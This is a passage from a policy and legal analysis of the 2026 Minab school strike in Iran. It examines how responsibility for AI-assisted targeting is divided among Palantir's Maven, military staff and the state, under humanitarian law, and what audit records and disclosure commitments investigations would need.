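After the Minab strike, Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Outlook India, which relays American press reports. It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The same article reports that Central Command's staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to identify outdated intelligence. If both accounts are right, each side thought the other was responsible for catching outdated intelligence.

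Palantir's position is reasonable about the data, because the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintained them. It is less convincing about the display, because an integrator helps decide whether users see how old a record is. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, says in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. CNN's report that commanders bypassed alerts suggests that Maven or a linked system gave such warnings. Outsiders would need the contract and the training material to tell whether anyone had promised staff more than these warnings.

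Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) points out that self-driving cars are a poor comparison for military AI, because the companies that sell them face regulators and lawsuits. Under the "government contractor defence", which the US Supreme Court set out in 1988, a supplier escapes liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A developer therefore has good reason to disclose that its detector confuses clinics with barracks if it knows this, but less reason to test for the problem.

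US courts are also reluctant to judge combat. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

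### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers argue that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004) made the general case in *The Responsibility Gap*, and Robert Sparrow (2007) made a similar one about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. Combined, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour well enough.
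2. Developers can't foresee or control what a learning machine will do in every new situation.
3. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon doesn't choose its individual targets.
4. The machine can't bear responsibility, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. So if it kills the wrong people, there may be nobody who is responsible.
6. A war is fought justly only if someone is responsible for wrongful deaths, so using such weapons is wrong.

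The claim that developers can't predict a model's errors is true of single outputs but not of error rates. Nobody can predict which clinic a detector will mistake for a barracks, but a developer can test it on 300 clinics and find that it gets 15 wrong. People are often responsible for risks they can measure, even when they can't predict each failure. For example, a company whose brakes fail one time in 20 can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which car would crash.

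When a person formally decides, someone has chosen the target, but whether she can fairly be held responsible depends on the time, information and authority she had. An officer with an hour, the satellite image and the power to refuse is responsible in the ordinary way, but one with 20 seconds and a one-line summary has little more control than the commander of an autonomous weapon. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because she takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

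Whoever gives an officer only 20 seconds to decide probably had much more time to choose that limit. Responsibility then moves up the chain of command instead of disappearing. It is harder to assign if nobody chose the time limit and it resulted from many small decisions.

Sparrow's moral premise is also open to doubt. If a shell with an undetectable flaw hits a house, nobody may be to blame, yet few people conclude that all artillery is wrong. It may be enough that someone is accountable for the decision to accept a known failure rate.

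Responsibility can get lost even when no learning machine is involved. Suppose each of the eight parties makes an error in 1 percent of cases, an acceptable rate for each job, and nobody catches the others' errors. About 8 percent of cases (1 − 0.99^8) then contain an error, although nobody was careless. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recommended against a criminal investigation. It thought the aircrew shouldn't be held responsible for a target that others had given them, and that senior leaders shouldn't be held responsible because another agency had misinformed them.

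### Whether commanders or states can close the gap

Armed forces hold a commander answerable for everything her unit does, and a superior can remove her for its failure without proving that she committed a crime. This ensures that somebody has to explain the failure, but punishing her in court requires more. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for her forces' crimes if she knew or should have known of them and failed to act. If her staff made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for her to answer for.

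A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if nobody can identify a guilty individual. Diakonia's *Accountability for Violations of International Humanitarian Law* confirms that the general rules on state responsibility also apply in armed conflict. According to Human Rights Watch, a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. State responsibility is the best answer to the case of eight careful parties, because the state built the chain and accepted its combined error rate.

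State responsibility is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and in 2018 the United States announced that it was ending a friendship treaty that Iran had used to bring cases there. Compensation also comes from taxpayers, so it gives the officials who neglected a database little reason to change. State responsibility therefore works best alongside discipline for individuals.

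### Verification and doubt

The main rules on targeting data are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. What is feasible depends on the time, information and technical means available. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) argues that the data must at least be reasonably current, and that using data many years old is hard to justify for a fixed building whose civilian use is visible in commercial images.

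In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele argues that commanders must assess both the target and the reliability of the AI systems that process their intelligence. This makes sense for an armed force as a whole, but an individual commander can't test a detection model on the morning of a strike. The commander can find out in a few minutes whether the model's accreditation covers the intended use and region.

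Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that speed will lower the standard. Once hundreds of strikes a day are normal, a ten-minute check may start to look unfeasible. But the time available for a check should depend on the target, not on the attacker's preferred pace, and there is plenty of time to check a fixed building.

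Under Article 52(3) of the protocol, if it is unclear whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school, is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. This rule does little when the target record is wrong, because staff who think a building is a barracks have no reason to see it as a school, so they never apply the presumption. The presumption would have applied at Minab if the analyst's 2019 note had reached the staff.

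The United States is not a party to the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to state that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contained no presumption of civilian status. Since a revision in July 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. An officer could argue that an old target record is such information, but the best answer is that she also had to verify the record.

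According to Just Security, American doctrine also accepts an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. Under the stricter reading, the target must actually be a military objective, and an honest mistake only reduces the blame. At Minab, this disagreement matters less than it might seem, because failing to take feasible precautions is a separate violation, and a belief may not be reasonable if nobody checked it against newer images.

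### Whether decision-support software needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own regulations instead.

Software that recommends targets is part of the method of attack if changing its threshold would change which buildings the missiles hit. This seems a better test of whether lawyers should review Maven as a weapon than whether the software itself destroys anything. Opponents of review point out that maps and binoculars don't destroy anything either, and nobody expects lawyers to review those as weapons, but maps and binoculars don't rank buildings for attack. Klonowska (2020) argued for including some decision-support systems in weapons reviews well before the war with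 Iran.

Even so, a review would probably not have prevented the Minab strike. Lawyers review a system before a force adopts it, and they would probably have approved Maven, because staff can use it lawfully. The outdated entry was in another database. A review could still have helped by setting conditions, such as requiring the software to block any strike based on a record that nobody had recently checked. Gbele notes that Article 57 refers to the means and methods of an "attack", not of "warfare" in general. On that basis, the duty to take precautions applies each time a force uses the software, whatever lawyers decide about Article 36.

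### Whether anyone committed a crime at Minab

A violation of the law of war isn't automatically a war crime. Just Security says the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and that even gross negligence isn't enough. By that standard, a strike caused by an outdated database falls well short of a war crime if nobody involved knew the building was a school. Human Rights Watch uses a lower standard that includes recklessness, which the Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted for attacks on civilians.

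Bo considers criminal intent more plausible. She agrees that failing to take precautions isn't in itself a war crime, but says that gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness. In her view, the failures here were so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. Her conclusion goes further than the published evidence, because nobody outside the investigation knows what the individual officers saw.

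According to Woodcock and Dorsey, a former DIA analyst said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts had repeatedly warned that records were going years without review. He also said the leadership considered this acceptable. This is one person's account. If it is true, senior officials knew that some records must be wrong, though not necessarily that this one was.

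Criminal law has difficulty with a commander who knows the general risk of hitting a school but does not know that a particular target is one. Suppose each of 1,000 target records has an independent 0.5 percent chance of describing what is now a school or clinic. A commander who attacks all 1,000 sites has a 99.3 percent chance of hitting at least one school or clinic (1 − 0.995^1000), but she can say of each strike that the target was almost certainly military. Courts usually judge strikes individually, so they may find no intent even though the campaign was almost certain to hit a protected building.

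New Lines Institute's *The Legal Implications of Targeting a Girls' Elementary School in Iran* calls the strike manifestly disproportionate because it killed many civilians without a military gain. But the legal test compares the harm and the advantage that the attacker expected, not the actual outcome. Staff who had made the earlier error of classifying the school as a naval building may have expected few civilian deaths.

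According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military code would be more realistic. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They wouldn't have to prove intent to hit a school. But the charge needs an identifiable person, and nobody could tell the *Washington Post* which agency was responsible for the school's entry. The charge also wouldn't generally cover DIA's civilian staff or a contractor's engineers.

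### What followed the strike

The Pentagon has a duty to investigate credible allegations, and it began a full investigation in March. Officers reportedly submitted it in April, according to *US Democratic senators demand Pentagon release investigation into deadly Iran school strike* (Guldogan, 2026), but in July the Pentagon still described it as ongoing. By October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth had told some staff they intended to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to sources in The Straits Times.

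Meanwhile, officials gave explanations that conflict with the public evidence. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise-missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base for about ten years.

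Members of Congress began asking questions within two weeks. On 11 March more than 40 senators asked Hegseth what the intended target was, whether the forces had used AI in targeting and whether they had prepared a no-strike list, according to Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026). More than 150 House members sent a letter the next day. In July, 25 senators demanded the findings within a week, with an unclassified version for the public, and asked for a plan to prevent a repeat. More than 70 lawmakers wrote again on 8 October.

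The Pentagon can ignore a letter, so lawmakers also tried to put the demand into the annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). It would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could therefore delay the report indefinitely by saying the investigation is ongoing. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would prevent this.

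The Senate's draft is also meant to force the release of the Minab report and other investigations into civilian harm. The final bill had not passed by 2 December 2026, when negotiations were in their final stage, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Committee majorities can issue subpoenas, so withholding the Minab report may become harder in 2027.

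According to Outlook India, the UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds for holding the United States directly responsible for striking the school, as well as a sports club in Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Iran's embassy in Austria said the mission had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed war crimes, which is stronger than the wording Outlook India attributes to the mission. The United States denied the claims. The families have little prospect of compensation from a government that denies responsibility for a strike.

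### The records an investigation needs

Outsiders can't even establish which model proposed which targets in Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by xAI's Grok. Völkerrechtsblog gives nearly 2,000 targets struck in the first four days and mentions only Claude. Investigators with the following records could settle such questions:

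| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Which image did the model process? | The original file, with its date, sensor, corrections and digital signature |
| What did the model report? | Its version, the class, score and threshold, and nearby candidates below the threshold |
| Who changed the result? | Every edit, with the old and new wording, the person and the time |
| What did a language model add? | Its version, instructions, source documents and answer |
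| What did the reviewer see? | The contents of the screen, the files she opened and for how long |
| Which warnings did people dismiss? | Each alert, who closed it, when and why |

A record of edits would show who changed "probably a barracks" to "barracks". A record of opened files matters because an officer may never read an alert the system sends her. If the log contains only final approvals, an investigation will tend to blame whoever gave the last one.

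Storage costs are no reason to discard these records. The full satellite images behind 1,000 targets, at 2.2 gigabytes each, would total 2.2 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard disk. Preserving the models is harder. Investigators may want to rerun the same version of a model on the same image, but the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products in October. Unless somebody kept the version of Claude that Maven used in February, nobody can repeat its work. Contracts should require suppliers to keep every version that contributed to a strike.

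People who fear blame may alter a log. Software can reveal this by calculating a short number, called a hash, from each entry and including it in the next one. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the following entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the later hashes, so an outside office such as an inspector general should receive the latest one every day. Bo suggests audit trails based on blockchains, which link entries in a similar way, but one trusted office with a copy of the hashes may be enough.

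Detailed records may also make people less candid. An analyst who expects prosecutors to read her notes might stop writing down doubts, and a written doubt was the one thing that could have saved the school. The US Air Force deals with a similar problem by running two investigations after a crash. One lets witnesses speak in confidence so that the service can learn how to prevent the next crash, and the other produces a public account. Militaries could investigate targeting errors the same way, provided they didn't use the secrecy of the first investigation as an excuse to withhold the second.

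### International commitments from 2023 to 2026

States have made several political commitments on military AI, none of them legally binding. In February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. At the same summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. The declaration calls for the data sources, design and documentation of military AI to be transparent to and auditable by states' own defence personnel, but it doesn't call for courts, parliaments or victims to have the same access.

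At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a Blueprint for Action. It calls for personnel who can understand, explain and trace the output of military AI, and for further work on traceability. It also states that people remain responsible and can't transfer their responsibility to machines. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, with 159 votes in favour, affirming that international law applies to military AI.

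Support had fallen by the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. The declaration affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages clear chains of command and, where security allows, sharing information about national oversight. The Minab strike came just over three weeks after the summit.

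A state could meet the traceability standard by keeping perfect internal records and still tell the public nothing about a strike. None of these documents sets a deadline for publishing the findings of an investigation into civilian deaths. A state could promise to release an unclassified account within, for example, six months of a strike. This would reveal few military secrets, and anyone could check whether the state had met the deadline.
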